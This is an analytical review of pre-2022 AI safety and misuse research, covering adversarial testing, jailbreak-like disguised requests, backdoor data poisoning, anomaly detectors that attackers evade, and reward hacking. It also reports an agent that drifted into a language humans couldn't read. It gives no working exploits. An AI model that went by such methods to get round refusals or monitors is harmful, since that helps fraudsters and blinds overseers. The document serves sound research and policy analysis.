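By early 2021, GPT-3 had drawn attention to text systems. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) consider systems that can act only by producing text. They dispute the view in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that such systems can do little harm. They argue for working on these systems first because language models were improving fast and companies can deploy software more quickly than robots.

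Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind discuss AI agents that deceive people, manipulate them, produce harmful content, or exploit loopholes in an objective. They trace all four behaviours to mistakes by designers. A designer may train a model on web pages full of prejudice and falsehoods, choose an unsuitable training process, or fail to plan for unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, researchers rewarded an agent for negotiating successfully but forgot to penalise it for abandoning human language, and it developed a language that people couldn't understand.

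"Alignment of Language Agents" limits its subject to unintended harms that are "due to a fault made by the system's designers". It lists seven other issues as out of scope, starting with malicious use. Its examples of malicious use include disinformation, the spreading of dangerous or private information, and a program for writing job applications that someone uses to defraud employers. The paper calls the seven issues important and cites earlier work on some of them.

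That boundary is hard to maintain in a paper about chatbots. The discussion of deception first sets aside people who fool AI systems and people who use AI systems to fool others, which covers most of what jailbreakers and fraudsters do. This leaves deception that no human intended. Kenton and colleagues adapt a definition from research on animal signals. An agent deceives a person if the person takes something false from its message (or its silence) and responds in a way that benefits the agent and would make sense if the message were true. The benefit might be a higher reward in training.

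A fraudulent letter about an imaginary hole in a pensioner's roof meets every condition of this definition except perhaps the last, that the agent benefits. The money goes to the user, so the letter counts as deception by the agent only if the agent's objective rewards it for the result. The benefit condition is useful because it separates systematic deception from ordinary error. But someone testing an assistant against this definition could find no deception even if the assistant routinely wrote fraudulent letters at its users' request.

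Kenton and colleagues include harmful content because it can appear without any malicious user. When doctors tried out GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients, it answered a question about suicide by recommending it. The paper also mentions information on how to make weapons. Giving this information to a curious person is a harm within the paper's scope, but giving it to a would-be murderer who asks for it counts as malicious use. The text may be identical in both cases, and the model receives only the request. Sorting harms by cause helps a developer see which mistakes in training to fix, but it is less useful for deciding what a model should refuse.

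Under distributional shift, the paper includes a deliberate attempt to trip up a model. Someone asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, and it gave a serious but meaningless answer. Another experimenter put examples of suitable replies into the prompt, which helped with some nonsense questions but not with many others. Both people chose their inputs to see what the model would do, but Kenton and colleagues treat the episode as a case of inputs that the designers hadn't prepared for. That is reasonable for harmless nonsense, but it would be a poor description of someone who keeps rewording a request until the model complies.

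### Adversaries who work for the developer

When alignment researchers wrote about adversaries in these years, they usually meant a program that tests a system on its developer's behalf. Christiano argued in February 2018 that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. One possible remedy was to train an adversary to find inputs that cause a catastrophe, then train the system on those inputs. An overseer would judge which outputs were catastrophic. The weakness is that the adversary may miss failures that later occur in use.

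Christiano was most interested in cases where a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, rather than fails through incompetence. Evan Hubinger built on this in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which is about systems that do well in training but behave "unacceptably" on some input after release. A chatbot that a user has talked into writing a skilful scam fits that description, but the bad goal is the user's, whereas inner alignment concerns a system that has itself learned a different goal from the one it was trained on.

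The most developed experiment of this kind is in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (December 2018). The paper starts from the fact that, with random testing, a tester needs at least $1/\epsilon$ attempts to be reasonably confident that a system fails less often than once in $1/\epsilon$ attempts. If a car company decides that one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, it has to test-drive at least 100 million miles.

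Their alternative is to predict where failures will occur. For a starting situation $x$, let

$$f_*(x) = P(\text{the agent fails} \mid x).$$

If the adversary knew $f_*$, its best strategy would be to find the $x$ with the highest value and try it repeatedly. People who find a working jailbreak and keep using it do the same. In practice, the adversary has to learn an estimate, $f$, and a good agent fails too rarely to provide examples. So Uesato and colleagues trained $f$ on failures from earlier in the same agent's training, when it performed worse. The adversary then draws a batch of ordinary situations, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

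Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in each of two simulations. In a driving game, where failure meant hitting a wall, random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to find a failure and the adversary took 5. In the other simulation, where a humanoid had to stay on its feet, random testing took a median of 110,000 episodes and the adversary took 33. Replaying situations in which the humanoid had fallen during training took about 10,000. Comparing the methods agent by agent, they report that the adversary needed a median of 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid.

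Part of this would carry over to human users. Someone attacking a new chatbot can begin with prompts that worked on the previous version, which will help if the two versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues had to make the same assumption about their agents. In their test, the adversary picks the situation but has no say in whether the agent's fall counts as a failure. Any defence against malicious users needs a judge who is independent in this way, and intent alignment lacks one when H is the user. Text is harder to judge than a fall, though, because a letter about a leaking roof may be honest or fraudulent depending on whether the roof actually leaks.

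The adversary picks its inputs from situations drawn from the ordinary distribution, such as different track shapes and starting postures, so this method would not carry over to malicious users. Suppose that ordinary users would type a certain jailbreak once in a trillion messages. An adversary that looks at 1,000 messages at a time would come across it about once in a billion batches, even though a malicious user can write it straight away.

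Uesato and colleagues also use their predictor to estimate how often an agent fails overall. They sample risky situations more heavily and re-weight the results to correct for this, much as in the method for distributional shift. The estimate is right on average for ordinary use, which is what a carmaker wants to know, but it gives almost no weight to jailbreaks that ordinary users would hardly ever write.

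Researchers later applied adversarial training to text, with people as the adversaries. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes a tool that helped people find failures in a filter meant to keep injuries out of machine-written text. Like jailbreakers, these adversaries attacked with words, but the stated purpose was still reliability in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic.

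### Answering to more people than the user

In 2020 Iason Gabriel, who later co-wrote "Alignment of Language Agents", questioned whether a system should follow its user's wishes at all. In Kenton and colleagues' summary, he considered aligning AI with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, and concluded that the values of society, or beliefs about those values, may be the most appropriate target. With that target, the fraudster no longer chooses $w$. If society counts a pound lost by a pensioner the same as a pound gained by anyone else, $w$ is 1, the letter is worth −1,500, and the assistant doesn't send it.

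Gabriel also doubted that researchers can solve the technical problem first and choose the target later, because different targets call for different data, which may be more expensive or less reliable. This is in tension with Leike and colleagues' view that their method works whatever the preferences, and the roof letters give some support to Gabriel's doubt. The user can easily rate a letter, but to learn what society thinks of it, someone has to collect the views of people who never use the assistant, including those the letter might be used to cheat. Kenton and colleagues ask who the target should be but don't settle the question, and they point out that aligning a system with even one person is difficult.

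Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, ask whether successfully aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make misuse worse. AGI is hypothetical AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. They discuss the philosopher Friederich's 2023 argument that a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do what its operators want, and so would give them enormous power over everyone else. Their reply is close to Gabriel's position. If the target of alignment includes everyone whose interests matter morally, no one is left out who could become a victim, so the definition alone doesn't prove that alignment leads to misuse.

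They are more worried about alignment techniques. A developer can use human feedback to make a model kinder or crueller, and anyone with enough access can retrain a well-behaved model cheaply. Training for helpfulness and honesty also makes a model more likely to answer dangerous questions accurately. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users keep finding ways around it. They argue that without any alignment, catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard and often practically impossible, because nobody could get the system to carry out a plan reliably.

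This claim is too strong for simple abuse, since a model needs no alignment to finish a hateful pamphlet. It is more convincing for long projects. A criminal who wants months of work from an AI system needs one that follows instructions and stays on task, which is what alignment researchers have been trying to build. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and note that they examined only a few techniques.

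They make a partial exception for robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. The adversarial searches of 2018 are an example. They argue that robustness research may not lead as directly to catastrophic misuse because it doesn't aim to change a system's goals, and that if it succeeded it could stop users from redirecting a model with clever prompts. One drawback is that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system, even if its developers had chosen its goals badly.

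## What did the agendas of late 2021 add?

Two agendas from late 2021 addressed malicious users. In September, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) asked researchers to build systems that withstand attackers and to find ways to detect misuse of a model. In December, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) stated that an assistant should refuse to help with dangerous acts. Neither paper studied what happens when a user tries to overcome a refusal.

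Four of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also helped write these agendas. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on *Unsolved Problems*, which describes itself as a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, by then at the AI company Anthropic, contributed to the assistant paper.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide machine-learning (ML) safety into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (spotting them), alignment (giving systems good objectives) and external safety (protecting the surroundings in which people use them). They list twelve problems across these areas and judge that progress on six would reduce the danger from "a person, system, or force that aims to attack, subvert, or deceive". In 2016, security and abuse had received one line each. Hendrycks and colleagues revised the paper in June 2022, but the September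 2021 version already contained all the passages on malicious users discussed here.

### Attackers who make small changes

In the section on robustness, the attackers mostly try to fool classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of neural networks that detect malware or intruders, which fail if attackers can evade them by changing their behaviour. They complain that most research had dealt with a much narrower attack, in which the attacker may change an input only slightly. Interest in this attack goes back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues made a network misclassify pictures it had classified correctly by altering the pixels by amounts that people typically couldn't see.

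Let $x$ be a picture, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the changes to its pixels. The attacker looks for

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y),$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's answer is and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, $\|\delta\|_p$. The choice of $p$ settles what "size" means. With $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any one pixel, with $p=2$ it is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, and with $p=0$ it is the number of pixels that differ. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, $p$ is $\infty$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.3, the attacker may lighten or darken every pixel by up to 0.3.

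Researchers then report how often the model $f$ gets the altered pictures wrong:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\big[\mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta_{\text{adv}})\neq y\big)\big].$$

This score is an average of worst cases, in which the attacker picks the worst small change to a randomly chosen picture. A malicious user picks the whole input, so even a very good score is little evidence of the worst that such a user can do. The scores were also unreliable, because finding the true worst change is computationally very hard and researchers had to use approximate searches. Carlini, Wagner and Athalye showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

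In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make a change that nobody could see, and found none. Well over fifty papers had studied attacks restricted to such changes, often citing security as the reason. A popular example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars, but a vandal with no knowledge of machine learning could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past a copyright filter, but the changes can be visible, because the audience wants to see the fight and will put up with an odd border or a cropped picture.

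The mathematical measure of size is also a poor match for human perception. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person, but it usually counts as a large change whatever the value of $p$. Defences built for small changes also did badly against other kinds. The best defence then available for handwritten digits had held up against changes of 0.3 per pixel. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, by as much as they liked, it failed completely. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries.

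One of Gilmer's co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to set the narrow problem. His earlier team meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. They mostly hadn't, though Goodfellow still thought that research on small changes could be useful basic science.

Hendrycks and colleagues take up the criticism. They point out that malware doesn't need to resemble a harmless program as long as it evades the detector, and they ask for research on attacks that people can see and that defenders haven't foreseen. They rate adversarial robustness as the least neglected of their twelve problems because it was among the ten most-researched topics at leading conferences, though they add that robustness to unforeseen attackers was still fairly neglected.

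Jailbreaks would fit that broader definition. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have. Some can make only invisible changes to a given input, while others can submit any input they like. A spammer falls in between and can write any email that still carries the advertisement. If refusing a request amounts to classifying it as forbidden, a jailbreaker is much like the spammer and can write any prompt that still produces a useful answer.

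Hendrycks and colleagues don't draw this connection. In most of their examples, the attacker wants a detector or classifier to give a wrong label. They suggest that a system might be practical to defend if outsiders can only query it, and only a few times. That is less reassuring for a public chatbot. If each account allows 20 attempts, 100,000 curious users have two million attempts in total, and only one user needs to post a result. Goodfellow had made a related point in 2018, in a passage that disagreed with the other authors. Goodfellow argued that it usually doesn't matter how much of the input space leads to errors. For security, it matters more whether attackers can easily find an error and repeat it, and whether it works on many models.

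### Noticing misuse

Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly discuss malicious users in their treatment of monitoring. They write that these users have a reason to try new strategies, because developers can more easily recognise and block familiar ones. They expect that people may eventually use ML systems for social manipulation, cyberattacks and research on new weapons. To counter this, they propose anomaly detection, which is software that flags inputs or behaviour unlike what it has seen before. The system can then switch to a safe fallback and call in a human.

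The detector would work as a refusal from outside the model, since a user who had talked the model into helping would still have to get past it. Hendrycks and colleagues foresee that attackers will use machine learning to evade the detector. This prediction is the best evidence that they had thought about users who try to get around safeguards.

But an anomaly detector, like the 2016 methods for distributional shift, will miss a harmful request that looks ordinary, such as one for roof-repair letters. It is more likely to catch a strange string of text that makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Even if the detector misses the string at first, the developer can block that exact string once enough people have copied it.

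Detectors in 2021 were also poor. Hendrycks and colleagues report that detectors for large images still couldn't reliably flag random noise as unusual. They want detectors that catch most hazards and raise few false alarms, since operators who hear too many alarms stop paying attention. This standard is hard to meet for a chatbot. Suppose 100 of a million daily messages are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,000 false alarms and 90 genuine ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

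Monitoring also covers backdoors, which an attacker plants during training. A face recogniser that guards a building might work normally except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The attacker needs no access to the company that trains the system. Uploading a few carefully made pictures, sentences or pieces of code to sites such as Flickr, Twitter or GitHub may be enough, if developers later collect them as training data. Wearing the jewellery is rather like using a jailbreak, except that the attacker created the weakness instead of finding one that already existed.

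### What a careful prompt can bring out

Large models can do things their designers didn't plan. GPT-3 learned some arithmetic as it grew, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. After the release of a model that links pictures and text, users discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (a video-game program) to a request made the pictures much better.

Hendrycks and colleagues warned, based on such cases, that a future model might, "when prompted carefully", make it easy to produce videos of child exploitation, suggestions for evading the law or instructions for building bombs. This is the closest their agenda comes to describing a jailbreak.

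They propose that large research groups scan their models for dangerous capabilities with a growing set of tests. One such capability is running malicious code that a user supplies. Researchers who find a dangerous capability would then keep models from acquiring it in training, or train it out of models that already have it.

If removing knowledge from a model worked, the agenda would hardly need a problem about refusals. However users worded their requests, they couldn't get bomb-making instructions from a model that had no knowledge of bomb-making. For specialised knowledge, removal may well be better than refusal. It is a bad solution for the roof letters, because an assistant that couldn't write them couldn't write honest ones either. The model has to keep the skill and decline some uses of it. None of the twelve problems covers how a model trained to decline can keep declining when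 a user rewords the request, invents an excuse or splits the job into harmless-looking parts.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that after trying to remove a capability, researchers may not be able to tell whether it is gone or only hidden. A model that has learned to refuse is a good example of one with a hidden capability, so they could count a jailbreak as proof that removal had failed. They also suggest planting hidden functions in models to check that detection methods find them. This would help a developer's auditors discover that a model can still write the instructions, but the developer would still need a way to stop users from exploiting this weakness.

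### Proxies, companies and hackers

In their discussion of alignment, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that both optimisers and adversaries can game a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. They retell a story about a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it. The breeders exploited a rule for their own gain, as a malicious user might.

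The research they propose is mainly about reward hacking, in which a system that learns to get high scores exploits the scorer's mistakes. Askell and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained models to rank computer programs by how likely the programs were to be correct. In some cases, the top-ranked program was less likely to be correct when the model had more candidates.

A scorer's mistakes could also weaken refusals. If it rewards a helpful reply to a disguised harmful request, the assistant will learn to give such replies. A more robust scorer would help with the disguises that appear in training. But a user who arrives after training isn't trying to raise a score, and can choose a disguise that nobody included.

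Hendrycks and colleagues trust principals less than most earlier alignment agendas did. They worry that companies which don't solely pursue the public interest will set the goals of powerful systems. They mention businesses that lied to customers about cigarettes, but they don't express similar distrust of the customers.

Malicious people appear again under external safety, this time as hackers. Hacking takes specialised skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues feared that someone could retrain a strong model to supply it. They call for ML tools that are clearly defensive, such as tools that detect intruders or find and repair flaws in code. These tools protect possible victims without relying on a model to refuse, so they still work against an attacker who has trained a model privately, without a developer's refusals. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this problem their highest ratings for both neglect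 and the chance of progress.

### An assistant that should refuse

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic defined an aligned AI system as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant tries to do what the user asks, unless the request is harmful. An honest one gives accurate information and makes clear how sure it is. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, and politely refuses when someone asks for help with a dangerous act such as building a bomb. Ideally it would also recognise "disguised attempts to solicit help for nefarious purposes". Many jailbreaks are attempts of this kind, and the paper was written almost a year before ChatGPT opened to the public.

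Leike and colleagues had left out the question of when an agent should disobey its user. Askell and colleagues address it in an appendix, where they define alignment as the overlap between how two agents rank possible outcomes. Under this definition, an assistant can't be fully aligned with two people whose wishes conflict. If one of them asks for a bomb to use against the other, an assistant that refuses becomes less aligned with that person.

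Like Kenton and colleagues, Askell and colleagues leave open whose wishes should count, but they write that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for the choice. Gabriel and colleagues later argued that an assistant has to respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. Askell and colleagues also saw that a developer could have bad aims. Their methods work for any set of values, so someone could use them to build systems for misinformation, censorship or oppression.

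### Fourteen polite conversations

They first tried to get this behaviour without extra training. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so they put 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in total, before the user's message. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate, and the model continued in the same manner. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations without much planning, before any of the tests existed. The team tried the prompt on models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

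None of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, which Askell and colleagues attributed to the "personality" that the prompt gave them. They called the result mildly encouraging but unsurprising. It suggests that a large model already has some idea of how a polite assistant would react to a request for a bomb. A personality set by a prompt is a weaker safeguard than a rule, because other text may suggest a different personality.

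A long prompt also uses up space that the model needs for the conversation. Askell and colleagues therefore trained copies of the models to behave as if the prompt were there. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the copy, they minimised

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

which measures how far the copy's predictions without the prompt differ from the original's predictions with it. On many of the tests the copies did about as well as the prompted models. A user can't tell such a copy to ignore its opening instructions, because it no longer has any. Whether that makes it harder to manipulate is a separate question, which they didn't test.

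To measure harmlessness, the researchers wrote about 50 questions, each with a better and a worse reply. The model didn't have to write anything. For each reply $a$ to a question $q$, they calculated

$$I(a,q)=\log\frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(a)},$$

which shows how much more likely the question makes the reply, and they counted the reply with the higher value as the model's choice. With the prompt, the models chose the harmless reply more often, and the larger models tended to do better than the smaller ones.

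With only fifty questions, a model that got 80% right would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The test also shows only which of two finished replies a model favours, and a model could favour a refusal but still write something harmful when composing its own answer. The researchers first worded many of the questions in several ways, but dropped the variants because they rarely confused the large models. This was the closest they came to testing disguised requests. It shows some stability under innocent rewording, which is much easier to handle than rewording meant to hide a purpose.

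The other test of harm used 1,000 sentence openings, half of which were already toxic, meaning roughly rude or hateful. Each model continued every opening 25 times, and an automatic detector scored the results. Larger models produced more toxic text without the prompt. Adding the prompt reduced toxicity, and for the toxic openings the reduction was greatest in the largest models.

This test doesn't include a malicious user either. When the researchers gave a prompted model the opening of a sentence, they put it inside a request for help finishing the sentence in a non-toxic way, and the assistant's reply began by promising a harmless completion. The plain models received only the opening. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the request itself, and the test shows how a model treats a user who wants non-toxic text, whereas a malicious user would ask for toxic text. The researchers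 also had to stop the models from inventing the user's next message, because it was typically a cheerful thank-you that lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt did.

Askell and colleagues also had contractors talk to pairs of models and choose between their replies, about 6,000 times. They told the contractors to ask for help with any kind of text and pick the more helpful and honest reply, but did not ask them to judge harmlessness. A contractor who requested a fraudulent letter would therefore have had good reason to prefer the model that wrote it.

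Askell and colleagues report no attempt to break the models' harmless behaviour. One set of questions was adversarial in that its makers designed it to make larger models give more false answers, but it tested honesty. Askell and colleagues wanted people to be able to probe an assistant "in any way whatsoever", and they mention that their chat interface could be used for red teaming against harmfulness. They planned to build an aligned assistant first and attack it afterwards. That order is sensible for a first experiment, but it limits their results to cooperative users and fixed questions.

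In the appendix, they write that developers will also want AI systems to be secure against alteration and misuse. They add that they did not choose their three criteria "with AI security in mind". On security, they cite Hendrycks and colleagues, whose agenda does not include refusals among its research problems. Anthropic published red-teaming studies of its own assistants in 2022.

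## What did research on malicious use recommend before 2022?

Researchers who studied malicious use recommended that developers control who could obtain powerful models, monitor how people used them, and have testers think like attackers. They feared fraudsters, propagandists, terrorists and hostile governments. Some also expected people to manipulate a model through what they typed. But most of the safeguards they proposed were outside the model, in reviews, filters and terms of use.

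### A cleaning robot bought with cash

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss what "bad actors" might do with AI. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), came out a year later and considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were among the 26 people who wrote it.

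*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) makes the same distinction between unintended harm and deliberate misuse as *Concrete Problems*, but focuses on misuse. It leaves unintended harm to AI safety research and covers people who deploy an AI system, or compromise someone else's, to undermine the security of others. That wording is broad enough to include someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to defraud pensioners.

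They sort the threats into digital, physical and political ones. Their main digital example is spear phishing, in which an attacker poses as a friend or colleague and writes a message tailored to one victim. If a message succeeds with probability $p$, brings in $G$ and costs $c$ to prepare, it pays when

$$pG > c.$$

If an attacker's message has a 3% chance of success and each success brings in 500 pounds, a message earns 15 pounds on average. An attacker who spends 20 pounds' worth of skilled labour on each message loses money. If software can do the research and writing for 10 pence, nearly every message is profitable on average, and people who previously weren't worth the effort become targets. Brundage and colleagues add that the attacker may no longer need to speak the victim's language.

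The physical threats include drones carrying explosives and, in a fictional police report, an office-cleaning robot used to kill a finance minister. The robot enters the ministry's underground car park at night and follows the ministry's own robots, which are the same make, into a lift. On the day of the attack it picks up litter and sweeps corridors until it detects the minister, then drives up to her and explodes. Investigators trace it to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash. The killer is an ordinary customer, like the arsonist with the wet mop, but the story is about how hard it is to find the buyer and doesn't discuss whether the robot could have refused.

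Brundage and colleagues discuss political threats such as forged videos, propaganda aimed at the people most likely to believe it, and governments using AI to sift surveillance data they previously couldn't afford to analyse.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) makes four main recommendations. Policymakers should collaborate with technical researchers, researchers should take the harmful uses of their work seriously, and the field should borrow good practices from computer security and bring more kinds of experts into the discussion. The report also presents more specific proposals as open questions, including whether researchers should assess the risks of a result before publishing it, whether companies should pay outsiders who report flaws in AI systems, and whether hardware makers could build chips that prevent people from copying a trained model.

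A few of these questions concern models that resist their users. One is whether anyone could prove mathematically that a system's goals stay the same when adversaries try to change them, which is close to what a developer would want from a chatbot that people try to jailbreak. Participants at the workshop were very sceptical that such proofs were possible for complex AI systems. Another question is how well a company that rents out a model can tell whether a customer's use is malicious, which soon became a practical matter for OpenAI.

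### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use language models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abuse. In February 2019 it released only a much smaller version of GPT-2. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

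OpenAI published GPT-2 in successive versions, an approach it called staged release. It hoped to learn from each version before publishing the next, and to give other people time to prepare. According to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, malicious use of the August version could still have changed the plan for the full model.

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) divide malicious actors into three groups: people with few skills, who may simply be curious; programmers who could build something like a spam tool; and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored ones. OpenAI monitored forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The talk had declined by May 2019. The researchers attributed it to press coverage, since the people involved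 seemed to know little about machine learning.

This is fair evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about state-sponsored groups, which don't plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

OpenAI's partners showed what a capable group might do with GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained it on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly learned the nuances of each ideology. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain picked the most readable fake news articles from each version of GPT-2 and asked people to judge them. People found the articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was around 75%, statistically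 similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles.

As a countermeasure, OpenAI published a detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models improved and noted that attackers could use the published detector to practise evading it.

They also considered people who attack a model through its inputs, as when trolls corrupted the training data of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. They thought this was unlikely to happen to GPT-2, which had finished its training, but saw a higher risk of "malicious prompts and context forcing". They concluded that future products "will need to be designed with malicious interaction in mind."

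That sentence anticipates jailbreaks by about three years. It hardly applied to GPT-2, which had no refusals to overcome. Nobody could have enforced refusals once the weights were public anyway, because a user who can retrain a model on extremist writing can also train it to stop refusing. Staged release can only delay such retraining. Students at two universities replicated GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model, and one group published its version.

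### Renting out GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, has a section on misuse that estimates risk as security analysts usually do, from the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would do. The possible misuses it lists include misinformation, phishing, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes. OpenAI's researchers had continued to watch online forums for signs of misuse, and had found few experiments since the spring of 2019 and no successful deployments. They also consulted professional threat analysts, who saw no discernible change in the operations of state-sponsored groups.

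One reason was that the models were unreliable. The paper imagines a disinformation bot that writes coherent posts 99% of the time. If it produces 10,000 posts a day, about 100 are nonsense, and a person has to check all 10,000 to find them. The paper predicts that researchers will eventually make models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious groups.

Alignment research helped bring this about. OpenAI trained a series of models called InstructGPT to follow users' intentions, and OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that developers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. The work had begun as research on long-term alignment, without commercial motives. The models were also less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text, but a model that stays on task is more useful to spammers as well as to developers.

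OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. Customers used the model through an API, which let their software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive text back. Brundage and colleagues had called this arrangement "central access licensing" in 2018. The provider decides who may use the model, limits how fast they can use it, and can cut them off. OpenAI (2020) gave the ability to cut off users as one of its reasons for not publishing the weights, since nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to have harmful uses.

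OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 to approved customers only. Before a customer's application could go live, its reviewers asked how risky and how open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI cut off applications intended for harassment, deception, spam or radicalisation, as well as those with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users".

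The rule on guardrails made customers responsible for guarding against malicious users. OpenAI suggested safeguards such as having a person approve the output, filtering it, limiting its length, or keeping the application to one topic. Suppose a shop uses GPT-3 to describe its furniture. If employees can enter only a product name and three adjectives, and the software cuts every answer off at 50 words, a fraudster will struggle to get a letter about roof repairs out of it. These limits don't change the model, which would still write the letter for anyone who could enter any prompt.

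This protection disappears in an application where people can type whatever they like. OpenAI knew this, and called open-ended applications especially susceptible to misuse. Two years later, it released ChatGPT, an extremely open-ended application, to the public.

Access control also depends on the provider keeping the only copy of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 that attackers might reconstruct a hosted model from its outputs, and that concentrating AI services in a few organisations would make misuse by those organisations more dangerous.

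### A filter on the output

OpenAI also gave developers a content filter, a separate program that checked GPT-3's text. A developer named Giada asked how the filter made its decisions in *How does the content filter work?*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The reply explained only that it labelled text safe, sensitive or unsafe and erred on the side of caution. Cosmin reported in *Other languages and unsafe completions* that the filter had flagged harmless Romanian text as unsafe.

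This kind of filter makes jailbreaking harder because it checks the model's answer. A user may find a prompt that gets the model to write a racist rant, but the filter can still block the rant. The filter can't do much about the roof letters, which may look just like honest ones.

OpenAI recommended that developers not show users any text that its filter gave the worst label, but left the decision to each developer. The filter could help an honest developer guard against malicious users, but if a dishonest developer ignored it, OpenAI had to notice the misuse by other means.

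### When anyone can sign up

In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list, citing progress with its safeguards. Developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI said it still reviewed applications before they went live and monitored for misuse. It also published a list of nine kinds of forbidden content, including hate, spam, deception and malware. It banned adult content because its system couldn't reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI would still review every developer's project.

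A review before launch doesn't stop someone who never launches anything. A fraudster who wants a few hundred letters can generate them while "experimenting".

A simple model shows how much the change could matter. Say that $N$ people apply for access, a share $m$ of them are malicious, and the provider turns away a share $c$ of the malicious ones. Each of the others sends $r$ harmful requests a day for $T$ days before the provider cuts them off. The total number of harmful requests is

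$$H = N\,m\,(1-c)\,r\,T.$$

If 10,000 people apply and 1% are malicious, a review that catches 90% of the malicious applicants lets in 10. If each of them sends 100 requests a day for five days, $H$ is 5,000. If 100,000 people sign up without review and 1% are malicious, there are 1,000 malicious users, and $H$ is 500,000 at the same rate of use.

Banned users can also come back under another name. If each ban leads to a new account with probability $q$, a malicious user uses $1/(1-q)$ accounts on average. When $q$ is 80%, the average is five accounts, and $H$ rises to 2.5 million.

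The provider can still reduce $r$ and $T$, but strict limits on $r$ annoy honest customers, and $T$ depends on how quickly the provider recognises misuse. The less the provider knows about its customers, the more it needs a model that refuses harmful requests by itself.

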